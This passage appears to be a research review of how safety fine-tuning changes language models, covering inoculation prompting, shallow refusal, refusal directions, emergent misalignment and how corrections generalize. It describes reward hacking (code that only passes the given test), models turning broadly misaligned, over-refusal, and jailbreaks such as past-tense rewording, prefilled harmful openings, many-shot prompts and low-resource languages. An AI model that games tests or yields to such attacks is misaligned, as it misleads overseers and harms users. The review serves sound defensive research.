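Lu and colleagues then added 3,335 harmless lookalikes with full answers written by another model, Mixtral. Llama 7B became less safe, and when they raised the weight of the penalty to compensate, it began giving non-English answers. They blame the model-written answers. The heavier penalty probably contributed, because text in another language can be very different from the harmful answer, and no example showed the model what to say instead.

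### Asking for the bad answer during training

Sometimes the same answer contains both good and bad behaviour. Suppose a training task asks for a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor, and the only test provided checks that the function returns 2 for 10. The example solution is a function that always returns 2. It teaches correct Python syntax, but also cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Penalising the answer would discourage both the cheating and the correct syntax.

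Inoculation prompting edits the request and keeps the answer unchanged. If the answer is code that works only on the test provided, the developer adds an instruction to the request asking for code that does just that. The developer trains the model on the edited data and leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. The developer hopes the model will learn to cheat when asked and write honest code otherwise.

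Two groups published the idea in October 2025. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it in four settings:

- **Coding.** They trained Qwen 2 7B entirely on solutions that cheated. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training.
- **Restaurant reviews.** Llama 3 8B learned to predict ratings from data in which every review that mentioned ambience had a high score. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy that this false pattern cost.
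- **Maths.** Gemma 2B trained on conversations in which the user's proposed answer was always right. Most instructions to treat the user as correct made the model less likely to agree with wrong answers later, usually with a small loss of accuracy.
- **Online arguments.** Qwen 2 7B trained on persuasive but abusive Reddit replies. Four of five instructions made its own replies less abusive than a rival method that only adds a safety instruction at test time.

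Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give an even simpler demonstration in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, though often still in capitals.

Tan and colleagues also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, but the models still wrote insecure code.

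Both groups propose roughly the same explanation, which follows from the supervised loss. Suppose a cheating token has a probability of 0.10 under the plain request and 0.90 once an instruction to cheat is added. The token's loss falls from 2.30 to 0.11 and the loss's slope shrinks from 0.90 to 0.10, so training pushes the model towards cheating only a ninth as hard. The instruction doesn't make correct syntax more likely, so the model still has to learn it.

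If this is right, instructions that draw out more of the bad behaviour before training should work better. In four cases, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how much an instruction drew out the behaviour and how well it worked. In a fifth, some instructions worked even though none made the untuned Qwen 2 model cheat, so the explanation is incomplete. Small changes in wording can also matter a lot. In the maths setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

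A model that has already had safety training may refuse the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its prompts often failed to draw out harmful advice, possibly for this reason. The most effective of ten rewordings was an instruction to play a villainous adviser.

### Where inoculation fails

The bad behaviour is still in the model, and a user may bring it back. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation increased the tendency to misbehave on request. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that even harmless prompts could trigger the bad behaviour. They trained GPT-4.1 on innocuous-looking answers that matched Hitler's biography, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as inoculation. Without inoculation, models trained on these answers gave Hitler as their name 31% of the time.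 Most of the inoculated models almost never did so without a system prompt, but repeating the training instruction brought the rate close to 100%. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0 to 90% between training runs. A different inoculation prompt worked in every run, and only very similar wording undid its effect.

Bad answers seem to do less harm in training if the model wrote them itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly when instructed to, then asked it unrelated questions with the same instruction. It gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In the second case, similar but harmless instructions no longer triggered any misbehaviour.

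A few clean examples also help. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used data in which only 5% of examples were free of the unwanted trait. They left the instruction off those examples, gave them a variety of ordinary prompts, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. Across six combinations of models and traits, this reduced misbehaviour under unrelated prompts and preserved more of the wanted behaviour. Mistaking a bad example for a clean one did much more damage than the reverse, so doubtful examples are safer in the inoculated group.

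Even then, a user can type the training instruction. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replaced it with a new token that they taught the model beforehand and removed before use, so that no user could type it. In one Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice, typing an English request for such advice led to misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, compared with 32% under Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method. But the token barely reduced sycophancy, as the Qwen model endorsed users' wrong maths answers 27.4% of the time, compared with 29.8% without inoculation. In two other models, an attacker with access to the weights could recover much of the harmful behaviour.

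Results conflict for reinforcement learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that inoculated models still cheated on 23 to 45% of coding tasks, depending on the system prompt, and lost most of the accuracy gain expected from training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated almost every time when given the training instruction and almost never without it. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has nevertheless used inoculation in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training.

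### Choosing a method

A developer who has both a good and a harmful answer to the same input can use preference training, preferably with the supervised loss added. The argument for this is based mainly on the form of the losses, so it is worth comparing this method with supervised fine-tuning on the good answers alone.

A developer who has only harmful answers can make a small model much safer by penalizing those answers while also training on plenty of ordinary data. Few developers need to rely on this, though, because they can usually sample good answers from the model or have someone write them. A penalty can steer the model away from advising when to approach the mother, but it can't teach the model to suggest that she have her own lawyer.

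Inoculation is for data that the developer can't clean. A law firm might have thousands of well-drafted letters, most of which also pressure elderly relatives. Removing those letters would leave too few to teach drafting, and rewriting them all might cost too much. The firm could inoculate the bad letters and train on them along with the few it is sure are clean. It should then test the model with ordinary requests, the training instruction, close variations on it, and the opposite instruction.

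## What does this training change inside the model?

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the desired answer, but many different changes to the weights could do that. After training on the house question, the model may have lost the ability to write advice on pressuring the mother. It may still have the ability but refuse whenever it recognises such a request. Or it may still give the advice in situations the examples didn't cover. In all three cases the model would pass a test on the training question, but its behaviour on new questions would probably differ.

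Most of the evidence suggests that this training suppresses harmful abilities rather than removing them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training makes existing patterns of refusal more likely but leaves in place the harmful abilities the model learned from its original training text. Building safety into the original, predictive stage of training may come closer to removing them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes models of 6.9 billion parameters trained this way. Unlike models that received safety training afterwards, they still resisted harmful fine-tuning after 10,000 updates on text related to biological threats.

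### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their safety-trained chat versions. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer written by another model. At every position in the answer, they measured how much the two versions disagreed about the next token:

$$D_k = \sum_w \pi_{\text{chat}}(w \mid x, h_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(w \mid x, h_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(w \mid x, h_{<k})}$$

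Here $x$ is the request, $h_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to position $k$, and the sum runs over every token $w$ in the vocabulary. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two versions give identical probabilities. It was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the untrained model would have.

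The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests. Forcing its answers to begin with a short refusal, such as "I apologize, but I cannot", reduced the rate to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing usually go on refusing, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by changing how answers begin.

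*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why training takes this shortcut. In the house example, "Before" starts with a probability of 0.05, so the slope of the loss at that token is 0.95. When the model reaches "your mother needs a lawyer of her", it may already give "own" a probability of 0.95, which makes the slope there only 0.05. Training therefore pushes 19 times as hard on the first word as on the last. Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Their proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain, but the probabilities they measured stayed well short of 1, despite rising sharply after the opening.

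Preference training has the same weakness because it scores whole answers. In the earlier DPO example, the log probability of the harmful answer fell by 7. Training could produce that entire drop by making the answer's first token about 1,100 times less likely and leaving the probabilities of the later tokens unchanged.

Most of this evidence concerns refusals, which are unusually predictable once they have begun. The desired answer about thought-stealing aircraft instead includes a calming exercise and a crisis line, which a base model would be less likely to produce unprompted. Training on such answers may therefore affect later parts of the response, though neither paper tested this.

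### Answers that begin badly and recover

After a shallow change, the model can still give harmful responses even when nobody is attacking it. Random sampling will occasionally pick a harmful opening, and the model is then unlikely to return to a safe response.

Ordinary training data doesn't teach a model to recover, because people rarely write an answer that starts by helping with a crime and then refuses. Qi and colleagues made such examples artificially. They took 256 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and trained Llama 2 7B Chat with the loss

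$$L = -\log p(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

Each refusal example began with $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, followed by a refusal. Half the time $k$ was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise $k$ was drawn at random from 1 to 100. Only the refusal counts towards the loss, so the model learns to recover from the harmful opening without learning to write it. To keep the model's other behaviour stable, the training data also included ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers, which received 80% of the weight in the loss.

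These are the rates of harmful responses before and after this training:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer already begins with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer already begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Altered sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Adversarial text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The KL divergence at later tokens also rose, as intended. Helpfulness fell slightly. A judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

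The table compares the new model with the original, so some of the gain could have come from training on 256 more refusals. Lyu and colleagues controlled for this by training the same chat model on the same refusals without the bad openings. It still gave harmful responses 80.4% of the time when the answer began with 50 harmful tokens, compared with 9.0% for the model trained on recovery examples. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the bad openings.

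The ability to recover from harmful text transferred only partly to new positions. When the harmful text appeared partway through a refusal instead of at the start, the model trained on recovery examples failed 22.3% of the time. Lyu and colleagues then trained a model on examples with harmful text at varying points in the refusal. This model failed 3.4% of the time on that test, but it was no better than the first model when the harmful text came at the start (11.0%). Longer stretches of harmful text caused more failures in both models. Later training on harmful examples could still make Qi and colleagues' model unsafe.

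Training models to reason before answering is another way to spread the change across the response. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for training such models, produced a high KL divergence throughout the response on safety data and a low one on general data. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write a short assessment of the request first, and most of the change occurs there and around the decision that follows. KL divergence shows only where two models differ, so these measurements don't establish that the later changes make the answers safer.

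### A direction for refusal

Other researchers study the model's activations, the lists of thousands of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes each token. They treat each list as a point in space and look for directions in that space that correspond to something meaningful.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions to look for a direction along which the two differed. When they blocked activity along the most effective direction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests and kept nearly all their other abilities. When they added activity along it, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, one declined to list the health benefits of yoga,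 saying that yoga could be dangerous.

This is good evidence for suppression, since the models could give the harmful answers once the researchers blocked the refusal. It also suggests why training on some subjects might affect others. If refusing requests about fraud and refusing requests about violence depend on the same direction, examples about fraud could make the model more likely to refuse requests about violence. They could also make it refuse harmless questions, such as ones about yoga, which would help explain why over-refusal spreads so easily.

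Later work, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), found that a single direction is too simple an account of refusal. It computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including safety refusals, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical similarity between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet pushing the model along any of them had almost the same effect, making it refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. When the safety direction was blocked, roughly 30 to 50% of the refusals of vague or impossible requests remained, so these refusals must partly depend on something else.

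If these results carry over to training, a developer can't fix over-refusal just by adjusting how readily the model refuses; the model also has to get better at telling which requests are harmful. Contrast examples are meant to teach this, and it appears to be a separate skill from deciding whether to refuse. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it. A model could represent a request as harmful and still comply. Similarly, *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports that two open models largely kept their ability to judge explicitly whether a request was safe after reinforcement learning had made them almost completely compliant.

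### The weights that produce harmful answers

Refusal is only half of the question, because something in the model must also produce the harmful answer when refusal fails. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights responsible. They collected harmful answers from models whose safeguards they had bypassed, and gave each weight $W$ the score

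$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

where $L$ is the loss on a harmful answer. Setting the weight to zero changes that loss by roughly $-I(W)$. A strongly negative score therefore marks a weight that helps the model write the harmful answer. The researchers set the most negative ones to zero, except for any that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

Removing only about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, was enough to sharply reduce harmful compliance under every attack tested. Compliance fell even when refusal was also disabled, and the models then often produced incoherent text. The models kept most of their other abilities. Instruction following declined the most, partly because the models had become more cautious, and they refused more harmless questions about money.

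The weights for different kinds of harm also overlapped. Orgad and colleagues identified weights using one category, such as malware, and tested the effect of removing them on others, such as hate speech, after excluding requests that fell under both. Removing the malware weights substantially reduced the other harms. The harm weights had almost no overlap with the weights for answering trivia questions.

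The altered models could still recognise a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so most of the knowledge behind them had survived. However, some restored answers looked like harmful advice but had no usable content.

For developers, the most relevant result is that the type of training appears to affect whether harmful answers can be separated from other abilities. In models without safety training, the researchers couldn't remove harmful answers this way without damaging other abilities. They then tested the open model OLMo 3 7B after each stage of its training. After supervised fine-tuning, harmful answers seemed separable, but not once the researchers disabled refusal. From the next stage, DPO, onwards, they seemed separable even with refusal disabled. This fits the idea that training on good answers alone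 mostly teaches a model to refuse, while training on pairs of good and bad answers also changes how it produces harm. However, this comparison covers only one series of checkpoints, and the DPO model had also had more training overall.

A shared mechanism for different kinds of harm gives some reason to hope that correcting one kind will also correct others. But Orgad and colleagues removed weights directly, whereas training on examples of desired responses may leave those weights unchanged if changing the refusal lowers the loss just as well. Researchers therefore need to test each correction on unseen inputs to learn how far it generalizes.

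### Bad behaviour that spreads, and its reversal

Fine-tuning a model on a small set of examples of one narrow fault can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, or of wrong advice on subjects such as health, law or car maintenance. They then asked the resulting models 44 unrelated questions. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

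They also tried the reverse, taking the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuning it on secure code for 35 updates of four examples each, or 140 examples (the paper says 120). Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous response. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to the insecure code, reduced misaligned answers to 0.5%.

Those figures are for the original 44 questions. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds were still above normal after 180 updates. The model trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Good examples from another field therefore stopped most of the general misbehaviour but did less to correct the specific fault. If the same applied to the house question, training on sound tax advice might stop a model from recommending bank robbery but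 leave it willing to help pressure the mother.

A smaller experiment used even less closely related examples. Tennant, Timm and colleagues, in *Reproduction, Extension & Mitigations*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 2,752 pieces of dangerous medical advice, after which it claimed that sharks are made of jelly. They then trained it on questions and answers derived from six optimistic essays and blog posts about AI. Its behaviour and factual accuracy returned to about their original levels. A reader pointed out that the experiment hadn't tested training on unrelated text. Any further training, regardless of its content, might have made the model forget the bad advice.

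In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between good and bad financial advice when training Qwen 2.5 14B. About 40 good examples were enough to restore the model's behaviour, and a second round of bad advice hardly affected it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the model became misaligned again when they returned to bad advice. Long answers may resemble those the model gave before any of this training, so training on them might temporarily restore its earlier behaviour. Repeats of OpenAI's experiment should also match the lengths.

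### Personas and rival explanations

Wang and colleagues think fine-tuning on bad advice brings out a character that the model learned from its original training text. The text contains villains, cynics and people who give bad advice as a joke. Making the model more like one of these characters raises the probability of the bad answers it is fine-tuned on, so fine-tuning also gives it the character's other traits.

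Researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into features, each with its own direction. Of 2.1 million features, they examined the 1,000 whose activity rose most after this training and picked out the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest of these responded mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding activity along its direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The rise in this feature's activity also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models trained to give bad answers.

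OpenAI's results don't fit well with a rival explanation, that the bad examples simply strip away the model's safety training. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training did not misbehave broadly at the start, but became about as misaligned as the ordinary version after supervised fine-tuning on bad advice. Orgad and colleagues also found that removing the weights for harmful answers did not prevent emergent misalignment. Removing a different small set of weights before fine-tuning did reduce it, though the models still learned the narrow fault. Weights identified from one kind of bad advice often worked for another. These findings support some shared cause of the general misbehaviour, though it needn't be a persona.

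*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) attributes broad misalignment to excessive training. In its main example, a model trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned by 40 updates, but stopping at 8 avoided this and preserved what the model had learned about the task. This finding is compatible with the persona explanation, since a persona could emerge late in training.

Rao and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the persona explanation. An earlier study had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes, but Rao and colleagues found no consistent link. They didn't examine OpenAI's persona features, though, so this is evidence against a different internal sign of misalignment. Their length result casts more doubt on the reversal experiments than on the existence of personas.

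Of these explanations, the persona account seems to explain best why the bad behaviour spreads, because researchers could both cause and reduce the behaviour by changing the feature. It is less well supported as an explanation of recovery. Whichever explanation is right, the model's good behaviour seems to survive somewhere in the weights. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model whose misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. Pushing its activations along an honesty direction taken from the original model lowered the rate to between 20.8 and 24.2%.

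### Predicting the effect from the data

If bad training data has a common effect across many behaviours, some of the damage should be predictable from reading the data. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given kind of failure, such as deception or sycophancy. The questions covered 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure.

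Leading language models did poorly when simply asked to rank a case where the failure increased against one where it didn't. They were right 48 to 65% of the time (guessing would score 50%). Chen and colleagues did better with a system that ranked pairs correctly 80% of the time, on models and datasets it had not seen. In this system, a model inspects the dataset and scores how strongly the data pushes towards each failure. A simple statistical formula then combines the scores with past failure rates and the target model's own tendencies.

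The most informative signal was the dataset's strongest push towards any failure, which had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of different failures that appeared after training. One would expect this if narrow bad data acts through something general, such as a persona, although the forecasting system uses no information from inside the target model.

OpenAI's persona feature may give a warning after training but before the behaviour changes. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, its activity rose when 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

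Developers can't yet rely on either method to choose training examples. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspicious conversations from a public training set, and the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice tests. In longer, open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, their advantage over models trained on the unfiltered data was within the margin of error. The forecasts also cover only the harm training might do, so developers can't yet use them to predict which good examples would repair a model most widely.

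## Does the correction reach inputs that were not trained on?

Researchers test how far a correction reaches by training on one kind of input and testing on others. For the house question, the closest test would reword the request. More distant tests would translate it into Slovenian, spread it over ten messages, or switch to another kind of harm. Corrections usually work on new requests in a form similar to the training inputs. Results are much less consistent when the form changes, and they tend to be best when the training data, or the tests used to choose a method, are varied.

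### The same request, reworded

Simple rewordings have got past the refusal training of many models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, reworded 100 harmful requests into the past tense, up to 20 times each, and counted a request as a failure if any version drew a harmful answer. Rewording raised the number of failures from 0 to 74 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 1 to 88 for GPT-4o. It worked best on subjects such as fraud and hacking, and less well on harassment and disinformation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests about harassment and disinformation contain more telltale words, which are often enough to trigger a refusal.

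These models are old now, but the repair is still informative. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took half of the requests, generated 394 rewordings of them, and paired each with the same stock refusal. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these pairs, mixed with varying numbers of ordinary conversations, and tested it on rewordings of the other half:

| Ordinary conversations added to the 394 refusals | Reworded harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless borderline requests refused |
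|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| About 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| About 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| About 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| About 900 | 0% | 61% |

The correction reached requests not seen in training, as long as they were reworded in the same style. But when training included the fewest ordinary conversations, the model again refused most harmless requests on the same topics. The model had no failures on 50 test requests, but a sample that small is compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%. The harmless requests in the over-refusal test matched the harmful ones in topic but not in wording. Harmless questions worded like the training examples would have been a harder test, because all 394 refusal examples shared that style.

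Recent models are less vulnerable to plain paraphrases. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, turned harmful requests into templates with blanks for the dangerous details, paraphrased each template twice, and filled the blanks in several ways. On one collection of requests, the paraphrases raised the harmful-response rates of all seven open models they compared, by at most 3.7 points. On another collection, the paraphrases didn't raise the rates. The details in the blanks mattered more, and a tester who tried only one filling per template would have missed about half of the templates that could produce a harmful answer.

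A developer who finds one failure can therefore gain a lot by generating variants of it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this with six kinds of attack. They gave a language model one successful example of each and had it write 1,000 imitations per kind, aimed at other harmful goals. The best of their five defences used the imitations to fine-tune a classifier that screens inputs. It cut successful attacks more than 240-fold for the same six kinds and more than 15-fold for altered versions it had not seen. Generating more imitations helped a great deal, but using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

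That defence used a separately trained filter, so the chatbot's own first response to each attack was as bad as before. The experiment is good evidence that generating variants helps, but it doesn't show that training the chatbot on them would work equally well. Refusals of harmless messages barely rose, although Peng and colleagues measured this on the same collection of user messages that the filter's harmless examples came from.

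### Another language

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found it odd that refusal training failed on simple rewordings, because earlier work had suggested that it carried over between languages. Later experiments show that it carries over between languages only partly.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, began with versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusals other developers had disabled by removing the refusal direction. They then trained these models with DPO on pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer, and tested them on 1,400 new harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. These are some of the harmful-response rates for the 70-billion-parameter model:

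| Test language | Before training | Trained on 2,889 English pairs | Trained on 2,889 pairs in each of 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.1% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Spanish | 76.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Polish | 88.9% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Slovak | 72.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Slovenian | 73.3% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| Average of all 12 | 67.9% | 5.1% | 0.5% |

Training on English examples alone produced most of the improvement, but one in five harmful requests in Slovenian still succeeded. Training in all 12 languages fixed this, though it also used 12 times as many examples, so some of the further improvement may come from the extra data.

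Transfer between two languages also depends on which one is used for training. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on one language at a time. It failed on 6% of Latvian requests after training on English, but on 35% of English requests after training on Latvian. Training transferred better between related languages. After training on Czech, the model failed on 4% of Polish requests and 16% of Lithuanian ones.

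The smaller model's results look better than they are, because the safety test counts a refusal in English as a success even when the user wrote in another language. With English training only, the model's average rate was 2.5%, half that of the larger model, but the share of its answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

Two features of this experiment probably favour transfer. Both models could refuse in several languages before someone removed that ability, so the training may have partly restored an old behaviour. The classifiers that scored the results had also helped to select the training answers. The experiment didn't include over-refusal tests in the 12 languages, so it's unclear how many harmless requests the trained models would have declined.

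Results differ for other models. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that after training on widely used languages alone, Gemma 2 9B had a harmful-response rate of 1.2% on a multilingual test. Qwen3 8B's rate was 5.9% on the same test and 23.4% on a second one.

Neuwinger and colleagues trained on many more languages, expanding 2,000 English requests into 44 languages and adding matching harmless versions. They mainly tested on HarmBench, a different set of harmful requests, in 60 languages. Supervised fine-tuning cut Llama 3.1 8B's harmful-response rate from 15.9% to 1.7%, and the rate was 2.0% after a further round of DPO. For Olmo 3 7B, the rate fell from 21.5% to 4.3% after fine-tuning and to 2.9% after DPO. Results improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included, which suggests that a developer needn't collect examples in every language.

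Some side effects were large. Llama's score on school maths problems dropped from 84.0% to 68.5%. It refused 4.5% of the matching harmless prompts before fine-tuning, 14.1% after it and 5.3% after DPO. Olmo's refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 28.4% and fell only to 19.8% after DPO. Some of those refusals may be reasonable, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

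A developer also can't find these gaps by testing only in English. One Olmo model gave harmful answers to none of the 200 English requests but to 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers to 13.0% of the English requests and 5.3% of the translated ones. Testing only translated requests also misses some failures. When Neuwinger and colleagues filled the blanks with local groups, institutions or events, the models failed about as often as with generic details, but fewer than half of the failing requests were the same.

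### A longer conversation

Most training examples consist of one message and one answer. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) shows that this can prepare a model poorly for conversations. Two existing single-turn training methods gave small image-and-text models safety scores of about 73 on single exchanges, but only 27 and 24 in conversations where the user adapted to the answers. Part of such a drop could come simply from having more turns, since a model that answers safely 73% of the time would get through four independent turns without a harmful answer only 28% of the time.

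But a conversation can also be harmful when every answer looks fine on its own. A user might ask how a power of attorney works, then what time of day a confused person is most alert, and then how to arrange a visit while a sister is away. Together, the answers give the user a plan to get the confused person's house. *TRACE* (2026) cites two benchmarks on which safe individual turns did not guarantee a safe conversation.

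Training on longer conversations improves safety, and the benefit seems to extend to short ones. *SaFeR-Steer* reports better safety in both settings after multi-turn training. Similarly, in *MUSE* (2025), training Llama 3 8B on multi-turn attacks alone reduced the success rate of a single-message attack in several languages from 80.0% to 42.5%, which is still high.

A long prompt can also lead a model to behave badly by showing it many earlier exchanges in which an assistant does so. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were long prompts of this kind that ended in a good answer, and the loss covered only that answer. The rest were mainly ordinary conversations. The fine-tuned model almost never continued the bad pattern, even on two sets of harmful questions not used in training. It also refused fewer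 harmless requests than before.

The prompts in these tests were no longer than the ones in training, so the result shows that the correction transfers to new questions, but not whether it transfers to longer prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate from the trend that failures on one set of questions would return at around 250 exchanges, which would need about four times as much text as their setup allowed.

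### Another kind of harm

There is little evidence for this step, because the studies above trained and tested models on similar mixtures of harms. The closest evidence is Wang and colleagues' experiment with a model trained on insecure code. Further training on correct health advice improved the model's general behaviour more than it improved its code.

A single named failure can have several causes. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the example of deception, where one model lies when pressured and another lies because its instructions tell it to. A fix for the first may do nothing for the second. The study, the largest test so far of whether corrections carry over to new benchmarks, therefore used hidden tests that changed the subject or the format but kept the same underlying cause.

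### Automated researchers and hidden benchmarks

Chen and colleagues had AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, look for training methods to fix ten failures in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a method, describe it in writing, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, and send the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents could build on each other's results.

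The agents improved the model's scores on three to five benchmarks per failure. They knew the benchmarks' names and the model's starting scores, but never saw the test items. One more benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

The rules made it hard to raise a score by copying, because the agents could not use any benchmark data, write the training answers themselves, or take answers from a larger model. A monitoring model checked the code for violations before each training run. The agents therefore relied heavily on the target model's own answers, which appear in 74% of the 1,601 methods they proposed.

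In the best method for deception, the agents asked a small Gemma model questions without any pressure, recorded its answers, and trained it to give the same answers when the question came with a bribe or an appeal to authority. They also added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement. The model learned to correct the false statement and accept the true one, so it couldn't do well by contradicting everything. These pairs serve the same purpose as the contrast examples used against over-refusal.

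Finally, each method had to pass a capability check on general knowledge, school maths and following instructions. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three lay entirely below the original model's. Only large losses led to rejection, because a score had to drop by roughly 11 to 13 points for this to happen. All ten methods they report made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The fix for reward hacking also lowered the model's maths score by 10 points.

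### How the study scored a fix

For each benchmark $b$, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is 1. A model that goes from 0.60 to 0.80 has closed half of the gap between baseline and optimum, and so has one that goes from 0.90 to 0.95. If the score falls below the baseline, the fraction of the gap closed is negative.

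The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over the $n$ benchmarks:

$$G = \left(\prod_{b=1}^{n} \text{closed}(b)\right)^{1/n}$$

Suppose one fix closes 0.90 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.01 on each of two others. Its ordinary average is 0.31, but its geometric mean is only 0.04. A second fix that closes 0.30 on all three gets 0.30 by either measure. The two fixes are about equally good by the ordinary average, but the second is far better by the geometric mean. If a fix leaves any benchmark at or below baseline, the fix's overall score is zero.

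These are the best scores for each failure, with the hidden test for each:

| Failure | Gap closed (geometric mean) | What the hidden test changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices between reward and ethics in text adventures |
| Deception | 82% | New situations that reward lying |
| Following planted instructions | 79% | An agent using tools |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% | An unfamiliar family of disguises |
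| Social bias | 60% | Two-person scenes with new occupations |
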